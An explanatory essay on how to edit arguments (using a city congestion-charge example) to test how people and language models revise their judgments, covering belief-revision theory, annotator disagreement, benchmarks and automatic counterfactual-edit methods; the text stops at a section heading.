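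The usual guide is the principle of minimal change, which Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* as accepting the new information while staying as close as possible to the old beliefs. There are often several ways to do that. Almeida and Casals adapt an example in which you believe that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that they are compatriots. Then you learn that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Giving up any one of the three beliefs restores consistency, and logic doesn't determine which one to give up. The leading theory, AGM (named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985), relies on a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant someone is to give them up, or on some similar ordering, but provides little guidance on where to find that ranking.

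The congestion charge raises the same difficulty. Imagine a reader who believes these four things:

- The city should charge drivers.
- A city should charge drivers only if it compensates poorer residents.
- The revenue will fund buses for poorer residents.
- Nothing else in the plan compensates them.

The reader now learns that the revenue will repay debt instead. The belief about buses has to go, but the other three still conflict, and there are at least two ways to fix that. The reader can keep the principle and stop supporting the charge. Or the reader can keep supporting the charge and give up the principle, deciding that compensation was welcome but that cleaner air is worth having without it. Each repair costs one belief beyond the one about buses. (Supposing that the council must have some other help in mind would also cost just one.)

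Park and colleagues' retraction formula, which does not use the old answer, allows only the first of these repairs. This suits a reader who supported the charge only because of this argument. But someone who has long wanted fewer cars in the centre may be surer of the conclusion than of any principle about compensation.

The smallest change can also be a poor way to find the truth. Baccini and colleagues discuss a simple case that a strict policy of minimal revision gets wrong, which can be adapted to the trial. Suppose a reader thinks that the trial coincided with the school holidays or with roadworks, and considers it least likely that it coincided with both. When the reader learns about the holidays, the smallest adjustment is to believe that the trial coincided with the holidays only. When the reader then learns about the roadworks, the most plausible view that fits this latest fact is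 roadworks only, so the reader stops believing that the trial coincided with the holidays. Further reminders of each fact in turn switch the reader back and forth between these two views. A reader who permanently ruled out whatever each fact contradicted would conclude after two facts that the trial coincided with both. Baccini and colleagues also prove that minimal revision succeeds in many other settings, for example when the possibilities are finite and the learner can observe what is false as well as what is true.

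### How people revise

People don't seem to aim for the smallest change when they revise their beliefs. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave participants everyday rules and facts, then an observation that contradicted what these implied. For example, the rule might be that people find it hard to concentrate when they are worried, but a certain person is worried and has no trouble concentrating. One can deny the fact (perhaps the person wasn't worried) or change the rule.

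In the first experiment, 62 people each explained nine such conflicts. About 83% of the classifiable explanations changed or rejected the rule, often by suggesting an exception, such as people who cope well with worry. In the second, 60 people read explanations of this kind, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and then revised the original statements. About 86% of the classifiable revisions changed a rule or made some broader change, and the rest changed only facts.

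Vasileiou and colleagues call changing a rule "non-minimal" because a rule contains more information than a single fact, but they acknowledge that classical theory treats giving up the rule and giving up the fact as equally valid. Their first experiment therefore shows that people prefer finding an exception to denying a fact, not quite that they ignore minimal change. The second experiment's result is unsurprising because every explanation participants read was an exception to a rule.

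The third experiment is better evidence. The researchers replaced each general rule with four statements about specific instances, so they could count how many statements another 60 people changed.

| Problem | Changes needed | Average changes made | Revisions larger than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1 | 2.14 | 72% |
| Two rules, one in conflict | 1 | 2.87 | 65% |
| Two rules, both in conflict | 2 | 3.81 | 64% |

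The extra changes can be reasonable. If good coping strategies explain why one worried person can concentrate, they may help other worried people too, so it makes sense to revise the statements about those people as well. People seem to look for an explanation of the conflict and then change whatever it affects.

Readers of an edited argument may do the same. A reader who learns that the revenue will repay debt may guess that the council is short of money and begin to wonder whether a council that needed the fees ran an honest trial. The editor changed only the clause about buses, but for this reader the edit also weakened the evidence from the trial, so a change of verdict wouldn't show that the buses were what mattered.

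### What an editor can fix in advance

An edit settles the new verdict for everyone only if the text supplies the rule that produces it and the question is what that rule implies. Suppose the argument included this sentence:

> By law, the city may charge drivers only if all the revenue goes to public transport.

If the editor then changes the argument so that the revenue goes toward debt, and asks whether the charge would be legal, the answer is no. A reader who says yes has made a mistake, however much anyone cares about asthma.

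The original question, whether the city *should* charge drivers, needs a moral principle, so the editor can fix a verdict only relative to that principle. For example, if a city should charge drivers only when it compensates poorer residents, and only the buses would compensate them, then the city should not adopt the version that repays debt. A reader who still supports that version may reject the principle. A principle that states a necessary condition, as this one does, is the safest to use because failing the condition settles the matter however strong the other reasons are. If the editor puts the buses back, the principle no longer rules the charge out, but it doesn't show that the city should adopt it. A principle based on weighing benefits against costs fixes a verdict only if the editor also specifies the weights, which may differ between cities.

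Without a stated principle, the debt edit has no single correct verdict, but the editor may still be able to predict which way a reader's view will shift. A reader who sees the buses as a benefit and cares less about the debt shouldn't become *more* favourable to the charge when the money moves from the buses to the debt. This prediction assumes that the edit hasn't changed how the reader sees the rest of the argument.

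## Setting the expected result when readers disagree

A prediction about which way a reader's view will shift is one of several forms that an expected result can take. Whatever the form, the editor should write it down before testing anyone, because most answers look reasonable in hindsight. From strongest to weakest, the forms are:

| Form | Example | What it needs | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
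| Exact verdict | Traffic in the trial fell from 10,000 cars a day to 9,000, not 8,000, so the cut was a tenth | A rule that computes the answer | Whether the reader can work out what follows |
| Verdict given a stated principle | The text says a city should charge drivers only if it compensates poorer residents. The edit removes the compensation, so the city should not charge | A principle in the text, and facts that settle whether the plan meets it | Whether the reader can apply the principle |
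| Direction | The trial ran in the school holidays, so the argument is weaker | Agreement about which way the new fact counts | Whether the reader takes the fact into account |
| Shift in the distribution of answers | Support falls from 70 readers in 100 to 45 | Many human readers for each version | Whether a model responds as those readers do |
| No change | "By a fifth" becomes "by 20%" | An edit that matters on no reasonable reading | Whether wording alone changes the answer |

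A reader can reach the correct verdict without using the stated principle. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) collected verdicts and reasons from people and language models on 500 moral questions. The models often agreed with the majority verdict but put different emphasis on grounds such as harm, respect and promise-keeping. An editor can check whether a reader used the stated principle by changing it and leaving the facts alone. If the new principle lets a city spend the revenue however it likes, a reader who was applying the old one should drop the objection.

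Predicting only the direction in which an edit will move readers' judgments assumes less than predicting their verdict, but it still assumes that a fact counts the same way for everyone in this setting, which holists would not take for granted. It also requires a rating scale, because a reader whose confidence in the charge drops from 90% to 60% will still answer yes to a yes-or-no question.

"No change" is the weakest form of expected result because it doesn't show which reasons matter. It is also less safe to expect when the original is borderline. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that surface edits to everyday dilemmas had little effect on models' verdicts, and that unstable verdicts were concentrated in borderline cases.

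### Predicting only the direction

The main source of direction-only results is defeasible natural language inference, a task introduced by *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020). Each item has a premise, a hypothesis that the premise leaves open, and an update. The update is a strengthener if a person who learned it would probably find the hypothesis more likely, and a weakener if they would probably find it less likely. In one example, the premise is that two men and a dog are standing among green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers. The update that the dog is a sheepdog strengthens the hypothesis, and the update that the men are studying a tour map weakens it.

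The part of the dataset closest to ethical argument uses about 10,000 social norms, such as the norm that you should help your family with funeral expenses. These items have no premise. For each norm, five crowd workers each wrote two updates, one completing the norm after "especially if" and one after "unless". One strengthener for the funeral norm was that your family has asked you to chip in, and one weakener was that you can't afford to. Workers weren't allowed to rephrase the norm or simply deny it. They produced about 96,000 updates to norms.

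Three workers then rated each update on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". For norms, they confirmed the intended direction of 90.1% of strengtheners and 84.6% of weakeners. They rated 1.8% of strengtheners and 3.6% of weakeners as having the opposite effect, and disagreed on most of the rest. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was 0.69 for norms and 0.62 for scenes like the one with the farmers, so people agreed about what counts for or against a norm at least as well as about what makes a factual guess more likely.

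Other edits will probably get less agreement, because workers wrote these updates specifically to strengthen or weaken a conclusion. An editor who sends the bus money to debt hasn't chosen debt for that purpose. Workers could also mark an item as impossible to strengthen or weaken, and the experiments left those items out, according to the dataset's page, *Defeasible-NLI* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020). With small edits, readers may also disagree about whether a factor changed at all, as Chen and Eger's students often did.

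The wording of an update can also reveal its direction. A model that saw the updates without the norms classified 71.6% correctly, compared with 51.6% for always guessing the more common label. Rudinger and colleagues add that the norms depend on culture, and they offer the labels as a description of what people think, not as a guide to what is right.

Cui, Milikic and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*, extended the method to causal claims in ten domains, including business and politics. Let $CS(C \to E)$ be the strength of the causal link from *C* to *E*. A supporter *A* and a defeater *D* should then satisfy

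$$CS(C \oplus D \to E) < CS(C \to E) < CS(C \oplus A \to E)$$

where ⊕ means that the reader learns both things. One existing automatic measure of causal strength moved the right way for 83.1% of supporters but only 17.5% of defeaters, because it raised its score for most additions of either kind. An editor who tested only supporters would have thought it worked well.

### Splitting the claim and rewording the update

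One update can strengthen part of a hypothesis and weaken another part. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) split hypotheses into single claims, which they call atoms. In one item, a man with a mallet and chisel stands next to his abstract sculpture, and the hypothesis is that he is trying to finish his sculpture for a church. The update, that he has taken his first strike against the granite, counts as a weakener for the hypothesis as a whole. It makes it less likely that he is finishing anything and more likely that the object is a sculpture, and does not affect whether it is for a church.

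OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 92.6% of whole items correctly but only 77.2% of atoms. Some of that drop may come from the format, since "no effect" was an option only for atoms. When GPT-4o misclassified an item's critical atom, the one the update affects most, it still got the whole item right 75.5% of the time. A model can therefore predict the right overall direction while misclassifying the claim that should have produced it.

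Splitting the claim also helps with the congestion charge. "The charge would be a good policy" combines at least two claims, that it would cut traffic and that it would be fair to poorer residents. If the edit moves the revenue from buses to debt repayment, support for the second claim should fall and support for the first should stay about the same. Readers who disagree about the policy as a whole may well agree on both predictions.

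Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, had people reword updates without changing whether they counted for or against a claim. This takes some care when the claim is a norm. For example, being too lazy to get out of bed counts against the norm that it's okay to cancel a job interview, and so does the rewording that you lack the motivation to leave a comfortable bed. The researchers rejected a version in which you feel sick and can't make yourself get up, because it replaces laziness with a decent excuse.

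If *θ* is the share of an item's wordings that a model gets right, the chance that it gets two wordings both right or both wrong, averaged over items, is

$$P_C = \mathbb{E}\big[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\big]$$

On norms, an older model called RoBERTa got 87.8% of the reworded items right, with a consistency of 91.9%. An early GPT-3 model was almost as consistent, at 90.9%, but got only 53.0% right, which is little better than guessing.

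### Disagreement that persists with more raters

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether raters disagree only because some are careless, in which case collecting more ratings would reveal the right answer. They asked 50 people per sentence pair how likely one sentence was to be true given the other. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs had an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they held back ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One model had a single peak, as one true answer plus random error would produce, and the other could have several.

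The ratings for most pairs had a single peak, but about a fifth of pairs had a substantial second group of raters. Where the single-peak and multi-peak models differed, the multi-peak model usually predicted the held-out ratings better, so the second group was not just noise.

More context didn't reduce disagreement either. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 when they compared sentences, and 0.56 when they read a whole paragraph first. Reading a paragraph is also more work, which could explain some of the increase, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the result preliminary. Still, an editor can't assume that more background on the city's finances would make readers agree about the buses.

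In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. They regularly tested the workers on items with near-unanimous answers. For two of their three sets, they chose items on which only three of the five original labels agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the items in one of these sets and 32% in the other.

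Extra labels resolved some items but not others. Three of the original five raters said a woman wearing headphones on a bench was definitely listening to music, but 93 of the new 100 said the text left this open. The new raters split exactly 50–50 between "definitely correct" and "neither" on whether someone gliding under a huge parachute was falling to safety.

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that even an exact split may come from one uncertain inference that all readers share or from several definite ones. To find out which applies to the congestion charge, the editor could ask readers how sure they are and what they think the buses were for.

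A majority label hides most of the disagreement among readers. Suppose 90 of 100 readers support the original charge and 60 support the version that repays debt. The majority label is yes both times, so the editor would record no change, although support fell by a third. If another edit lowers support from 52 to 48, the majority label flips, although a difference that small could easily be chance. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) notes that majority labels may also conflict just because different people labelled two similar texts. An editor should therefore show both versions to the same people, or to large groups chosen at random.

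*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compares a model with human readers using the probability *p* that a person says yes and the model's estimate of it, *p̂*. It checks the amount of disagreement separately from the distribution. The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so a model that predicts 0.8 when *p* is 0.2 matches the amount of disagreement exactly even though its distribution is badly wrong. After an edit, the editor can also compare the change in *p̂* with the change in *p*.

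Repeated yes-or-no answers from a model may estimate *p̂* poorly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes studies based on the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about dilemmas for self-driving cars. Larger models matched people's overall preferences closely but expressed them almost deterministically, while human responses were more graded. A model could therefore answer yes a hundred times both before and after an edit, even if the edit made it less confident.

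### Using the results of real policies

Some disagreements are about facts that research can settle. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) uses 40 questions about the effects of real policies and other social changes. Each question needed at least one peer-reviewed study with a credible way of isolating the effect, such as a randomised trial or a comparison of trends in places with and without the policy. The study's finding, which had to be a clear increase, a clear decrease or no significant change, became the right answer.

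The questions fall into three groups, by whether an informed layperson would find the result obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. In one counter-intuitive case, daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and parents were late more often. The usual explanation is that parents stopped feeling obliged to be on time and treated the fine as a price.

Four models answered every question ten times under each of five prompts. GPT-5.2 got 96.3% right, while the older GPT-4.1 got 67.6%. Across all four, accuracy was only 39% on the daycare question and 38% on whether laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns raise violent crime (the chosen study found that they do). But on questions with three options, the models got 69% of the counter-intuitive ones right and 68.2% of the obvious ones, so the counter-intuitive questions were not harder as a group. Prompting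 for step-by-step reasoning, however, raised accuracy by 26.7 points on obvious questions and only 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones.

The grouping is open to dispute, since three annotators who checked it reached a kappa of only 0.32. The models scored 98.7% on the yes-or-no questions, but the right answer to at least 13 of those 14 questions was no, so answering no every time would have scored at least 93%.

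Published results can establish the direction of an effect stated in a premise, such as whether a charge cuts traffic, but not whether the reduction is worth the cost to drivers. Researchers may also disagree about the premise itself, as Yanjie He acknowledges they still do about the handgun result. When an edit contradicts published research, the expected result should follow the edited text. For example, if the text says that fines made parents in one town more punctual, a model that relies on the daycare study instead has ignored the edit.

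### Grading an answer with no single right conclusion

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, grade an answer's reasoning without requiring a particular conclusion. Their benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions about science, history and society. To show how good answers can differ, they ask what would have happened if people had never widely adopted smartphones. One good answer might describe the slower spread of mobile internet, and another might describe the devices people would have carried instead.

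GPT-5.4 grades each answer in two ways. First, it breaks the answer into claims and draws an arrow wherever one claim is supposed to cause or lead to another. An arrow passes if the answer clearly expresses that link in that direction. GPT-5.4 then scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each of several criteria written for that question, such as whether it stays faithful to the premise, covers the main mechanisms and admits uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two parts:

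$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} s(e) + \frac{1}{10n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j\right)$$

Here *E* is the set of arrows, *s*(*e*) is 1 if arrow *e* passes and 0 if it doesn't, and $r_j$ is the score on the *j*th of *n* criteria.

GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, at 64.6%, and the lowest score was 52.0%. Among answers that scored below 60%, the most common fault for every model was a missing or unsupported causal step. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.8% of these answers also drifted from the premise, which is the same mistake as ignoring an edit. The automatic scores correlated at 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between human graders.

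Wang and colleagues emphasise that the arrows measure whether an explanation is coherent, not whether it is true, so a clearly stated falsehood can pass. For the congestion charge with debt repayment, the criteria might require an answer to treat the bus money as gone, keep the trial's result, mention what poorer drivers lose, and name the deciding principle. An answer of yes and an answer of no could then both get full marks.

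### When even the direction depends on the aim

Business strategy can leave even less to predict. Here is an invented argument from a company that makes petrol generators:

> We should start selling home batteries. Our only rival spends £80 to make one, and we could do it for £70.

An editor lowers the rival's cost to £72. This weakens the argument if the board wants to make money from batteries. Suppose buyers choose the cheaper battery, the rival won't sell below cost, and the company could sell 1,000 a month. By charging just under the rival's cost, the company would earn almost £10,000 a month before the edit and almost £2,000 after it. If a battery line costs £6,000 a month to run, the company should enter the market in the first case and stay out in the second.

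But the board may care more about its generators. The rival can now sell batteries for less, and households that buy one may not need a generator. For this board, the rival's lower costs make offering a battery more urgent, even at a loss. The two boards accept the same figures but disagree about whether the edit strengthens or weakens the argument.

An editor can settle the direction by adding an aim, such as "judge this only by the monthly profit from batteries". Once the direction is set, the sales figures and price assumptions determine the verdict. Without a stated aim, the editor should accept either direction and ask which aim the reader had in mind.

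The expected result also depends on why the rival's costs fell. If both companies buy parts from a supplier that has cut its prices, the company's own costs will also fall, and it may keep its £10 advantage. The editor can rule this out by stating that the company's cost is still £70.

### Expected results for three edits to the congestion charge

For the congestion-charge argument, an editor might write down these predictions before testing. Ratings run from 0 to 100.

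| Edit | Question | Expected result | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add that the trial ran in the school holidays, when traffic falls anyway | How likely is a permanent charge to cut traffic by about a fifth? | Lower rating | A rating that stays the same or rises |
| The same | How strongly does the argument support the charge? | Lower or unchanged rating | A higher rating |
| The revenue will repay the city's debt instead of funding buses | How fair is the plan to poorer residents? | Lower rating | A rating that stays the same or rises |
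| The same, with a stated rule that a city should charge drivers only if it compensates poorer residents, and a statement that nothing else in the plan does so | Under this rule, should the city charge drivers? | No | Yes |
| The same, without the rule | Should the city charge drivers? | The shift found among human readers | A clearly different shift |
| "By a fifth" becomes "by 20%" | Should the city charge drivers? | No change | More changed answers than when readers judge the same text twice |

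The holiday edit gets two predictions because it undercuts only the evidence from the trial. A reader who mainly wanted the buses could reasonably give the whole argument the same rating as before, but should still be less confident about the effect on traffic.

The debt edit needs human readers only for the question without the rule. If support among 200 readers falls from 70% to 45%, the editor can check whether a model's support falls by a similar amount. A single yes from the model would not be an error, since 45% of the readers also said yes.

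## Using language models to write the edits

The experts who wrote contrast sets by hand usually needed a few minutes for each edit. A language model can write one in seconds, but an automatic method needs a test for whether the edit succeeded. Many methods simply check whether a classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) puts the edited text in a different category from the original.

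### Masking words and filling the gaps

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, built an early method of this kind. MiCE uses two models. The predictor is the classifier they want to explain, for example one that labels film reviews positive or negative. The editor, an older language model called T5, writes the changes. The method works like this:

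1. Find the influential words. Calculate how strongly the predictor's score for a label responds to a small change in each word's numerical representation, and mask the words with the strongest response.
2. Train the editor to restore them. It receives the masked review with the label in front, so it learns which words go with "positive" and which with "negative".
3. Swap the label. Mask the influential words in a new review, put the opposite label in front, and let the editor fill the gaps.
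4. Search for a small edit. Try masking different shares of the text, up to 55%, with 15 versions for each share. Keep the three versions that bring the predictor closest to the new label and edit those again, for up to three rounds. Stop once a version flips the label.

MiCE flipped the label of all 5,000 film reviews in the test and changed about 17% of the words on average. When Ross and colleagues skipped the training in step 2, the edits were twice as large. On multiple-choice reading questions, MiCE flipped more than 91% of answers but changed about a third of the words.

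MiCE's edits were nearly as small as human ones, but often in different places. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. One review praises a film's characters and "outstanding acting abilities" and ends with a score of 7/10. MiCE changed the score to 4/10 and left the praise alone, and the prediction switched from positive to negative.

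This edit is useful for explaining the predictor. It led Ross and colleagues to check other small edits, and they found that MiCE removed and inserted numerical scores far more often than expected by chance. The predictor had apparently learned to base its predictions on the score rather than the rest of the review. But the edit would be a poor one for someone who wanted a negative review, because nearly all the text is still praise.

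### Rewriting until the label flips

Newer methods use a general-purpose language model to rewrite the text. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, in which the model receives the original text, its current label and a target label, and writes an edited version. The classifier then labels that version, and the process stops if the label matches the target. Otherwise the model receives its failed attempt with feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

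The feedback can take several forms. Suppose a classifier labels the congestion-charge argument "convincing" and the target is "unconvincing". After a failed attempt, the feedback might be:

- Confidence: the classifier is still 92% sure of its label.
- Word importance: "trial" and "asthma" influenced the label most.
- Verbal feedback: the new version still gives two good health reasons. (A language model writes this criticism.)

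A fourth option combines all three. Wang, Wang and Feldhus compared iFlip with three other methods on film reviews, news articles sorted by topic, and sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. These are the shares of labels that each method flipped when Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of three models they tried, wrote the edits:

| Method | How it works | Film reviews | News topics | Pairs, first sentence edited | Pairs, second sentence edited |
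|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | One direct request | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |
| CGG | One request that lists influential words | 88.7% | 52.6% | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| Causal What-Ifs | Repeated self-criticism | 92.2% | 63.6% | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| iFlip | Repeated attempts with verbal feedback | 99.6% | 90.0% | 56.6% | 68.0% |
| iFlip | Repeated attempts with combined feedback | 100% | 97.5% | 59.2% | 60.2% |

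Averaged over all settings, iFlip's flip rate was 78.8% higher in relative terms than that of the other methods, but its edits were 4.95% less similar in meaning to the originals. Three people who compared edits of ten news articles rated iFlip with verbal feedback 5.13 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, against 2.93 for FIZLE and 2.67 for CGG.

The sentence-pair task is the closest of the three to argument, because its label depends on the logical relation between two statements. Every method in the table except FIZLE did worse on it than on the other two. Wang, Wang and Feldhus suggest that changing the most influential words is often not enough to reverse a logical relation.

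Much of iFlip's advantage may come from making many attempts and keeping the first one that works, and the feedback may matter less. With the smallest model, OLMo2-7B, iFlip beat all three competitors on every task even when it gave no feedback and just let the model try again. On edits to the first sentence of a pair, pointing to *randomly* chosen words produced a flip rate of 67.2%, compared with 55.8% to 62.4% for pointing to the influential words. Stopping at the first success also mattered a great deal, because further rewriting sometimes undid a successful flip.

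### What a flipped label leaves open

When edits are meant to explain a classifier, it makes sense to stop editing once the classifier's label flips. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, distinguish flipping that label from changing the *correct* label, which is the aim when the edits will serve as training data. An edit to an argument usually has the second aim, or at least needs a reason why the conclusion should change, which a flipped label doesn't provide.

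Suppose an editor wants to know whether a model's answer depends on the buses, and uses a loop like iFlip with that model as the classifier. The first edit sends the revenue to debt instead, and the answer doesn't change. This suggests that the answer didn't depend on the buses, which is what the editor wanted to find out. But the loop rejects the edit as a failure and keeps requesting new versions until one flips the answer, perhaps by saying that the trial raised traffic instead of cutting it. The loop then returns that version. It might also accept an edit that changed "trial" to "scheme" if that happened to flip the answer, even though the argument would be no weaker.

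A different model can judge whether an edit has changed the correct label, but the measured success rate depends heavily on which model is the judge. *Truth or Twist?* tested two methods of writing edits, with five models as writers and 15 as judges. People also labelled samples of 45 edits. When Qwen2.5-32B edited news articles using one of the methods, Qwen2.5-72B judged 78% of the edits successful, a fine-tuned RoBERTa judged 35% successful, and people judged 62% successful.

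The judges also usually overestimated how many film-review edits succeeded, but underestimated success on sentence pairs. Llama3-70B counted 86% of its own film-review edits as successful, while people counted 42%, and every other judge's figure was also far above the human one. On sentence pairs, people found that every edit they saw had changed the correct label, but the judges put the share between 38% and 86%.

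Model judges agreed with people most often when they came from a different model family than the model that wrote the edits and had no extra training on the dataset. Judges with that training were usually better at labelling ordinary texts from the dataset but often worse at labelling edited ones. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of about 23 percentage points, so Wang, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that full automation is inadequate. People broadly agree on what makes a review positive, but a judge deciding whether a city should still charge drivers also has to choose a warrant.

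### Models that edit their own inputs

An editor can also ask the model under test what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this, using questions simple enough that the researchers could check every possible edit. In one task, a model read a person's age and education and predicted whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers could ask about all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education and find the smallest change that would flip each answer. They built similar tasks about house prices and heart disease, with four facts in each.

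After answering, the model had to revise the facts so that it would have given the opposite answer. It then answered the revised question in a new conversation. If *z* is the original case, *z′* the model's revision and *z\** the closest case that would have flipped the answer, the excess distance is

$$d(z, z') - d(z, z^*)$$

where *d* runs from 0 for identical cases to 1 for opposite ends of the dataset. An excess of 0 means that no smaller edit would have worked.

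The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, all of which now have newer successors. When the prompt just asked for a revision that would flip the answer, the models almost always succeeded, but their edits were much too large. o3 succeeded every time, with an average excess of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. To push a house above $1.5 million, it often chose the largest house possible, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. An edit that large would flip almost anyone's answer, so we can learn little from it about what o3 was relying on.

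When the prompt asked for the *smallest* change that would work, the models usually changed too little, and their average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The edits that succeeded were close to minimal, but across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of attempts found the smallest successful edit, up from 2.9% without the instruction.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, since o3 always identified the closest of four cases in a separate test. Unstable answers don't explain it either. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. In the 30 samples they read of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if another model would be judging the case. But prompting it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from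 21.4% to 23.3%.

Training may help more than prompting. *Macro* (2026) trained models to prefer edits that were both successful and small. Success rose by 12.55% and the edits became slightly smaller on average, so greater success does not always require larger edits.

Mistakes are easier to see in mathematics. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first 2 pounds of jelly beans to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. It then answered its own revised problem with 26. Most models in the study succeeded at this kind of edit less than 10% of the time.

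Success on these problems rose sharply when the models could still see the earlier conversation, including the target answer. An editor should therefore always ask about the edited text in a new conversation. It is less clear that the model should *write* the edit without seeing its original answer. In Kalyvas and colleagues' experiments, models that wrote edits in the same conversation as their first answer had the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 settings.

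### Changing the facts to suit the edit

A request for a small edit doesn't specify which facts have to stay the same. CoBe, the benchmark that the Oswald and fractured-femur examples come from, tests whether models can identify those facts. Raghavan and colleagues wrote a core set of short scenarios, used a language model to produce variations, and checked the variations by hand. This gave 2,377 scenarios averaging 38 words. Models had to rewrite each scenario to show what would have happened if one thing had been different.

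Each scenario comes with a list of facts that should change and a list of facts that shouldn't, so that differently worded answers can all be right. A judge model looks for five kinds of error, and a single error makes the answer wrong. All five could also occur in the congestion-charge argument:

| Error | Example from CoBe | Congestion charge, with the revenue going to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Changing something the edit does not affect | To stop a steel alloy from fracturing, the model gives it a different carbon content | The trial now cuts traffic by a tenth |
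| Leaving an effect as it was | Rain cancels Timmy's football practice. The rewrite gives him badminton practice, but the court is also too wet | Poorer residents still get their buses |
| Using the wrong connecting word | "Due to" a heatwave, a server room stays cool | "Despite" repaying debt, the city should charge drivers |
| Moving a quantity the wrong way | A studio streams a film on its opening day. The rewrite praises its digital sales when box-office takings should fall | The city's debt grows |
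| Changing unstated background | A woman walking east faces the morning sun. In the evening she still faces it | The council is now close to insolvency |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Pro scored 55.7%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%, an average of 53.94%. All three companies have since released newer models. Five smaller open models scored from 33.6% (Llama3-8B) to 48.5% (Gemma-27B). The most common error was changing something the edit didn't affect.

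In the femur example, the edit was meant to produce a training case about staff who report a bad decision, but once Claude Opus 4.7 had removed the fracture, the staff had nothing to report. Similarly, if a model redirects the bus money to debt repayment and also adds that the city badly needs to repay its debt, the edited argument gains a new reason for the charge. A reader who still says yes might be responding to that new reason.

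The scores probably understate what the models can do. On a sample of 100 answers, a majority of three human raters accepted 67, while the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, accepted only 48. Raghavan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the judge's stricter standard for grammar and better knowledge of science. All three raters agreed on only 65 of the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was also one of the models tested, but its own answers received the lowest score of the three leading models.

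Some of the scenarios also have more than one reasonable reading. In one, the narrator plans to attend a morning ceremony at a temple, hears that nearby parking fills up early, and leaves home before sunrise. The edit makes parking plentiful all morning. GPT-5.4-Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise, and the judge marked this wrong because someone attending a morning ceremony would have to leave before sunrise anyway. But many readers would assume that the narrator left early because of the parking. The text doesn't give the reason, just as the congestion-charge argument doesn't specify what the buses are for.

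### Choosing which link to break

An editor can avoid relying on a flipped label by deciding which inference to damage before anyone writes the new text. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, did this with nearly 150 papers on artificial intelligence, to test whether systems that write peer reviews notice bad reasoning. A language model first listed each paper's main findings, the conclusions behind each finding and the results behind each conclusion. It then damaged one of these links at a time:

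- A finding could claim too much. A system that "outperforms text-only baselines" and earlier speech models now "outperforms all existing models".
- A conclusion could gain a result that nobody had measured. A 5% improvement in accuracy came with "an even greater improvement of 7%" that had no experiment behind it.
- A result could become too weak for its conclusion. A consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

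The model then found the passages, captions and tables that mentioned the altered item and changed them to match. A judge model checked the new paper, and if it rejected the edit, the process started again with another finding. The researchers also made control edits, such as switching between British and American spelling.

The edits did not depend on how the automatic reviewers reacted. The study's main result is that the damaged reasoning had no significant effect on their reviews. A loop that kept rewriting each paper until its review changed would have hidden this.

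The method still needs someone to judge whether the link is broken, which can depend on how strong the conclusion is. For example, a consistency score of 0.807 may be too low to support the conclusion that ChatGPT is highly consistent, but high enough to support the conclusion that it is fairly consistent.

### A prompt for the congestion charge

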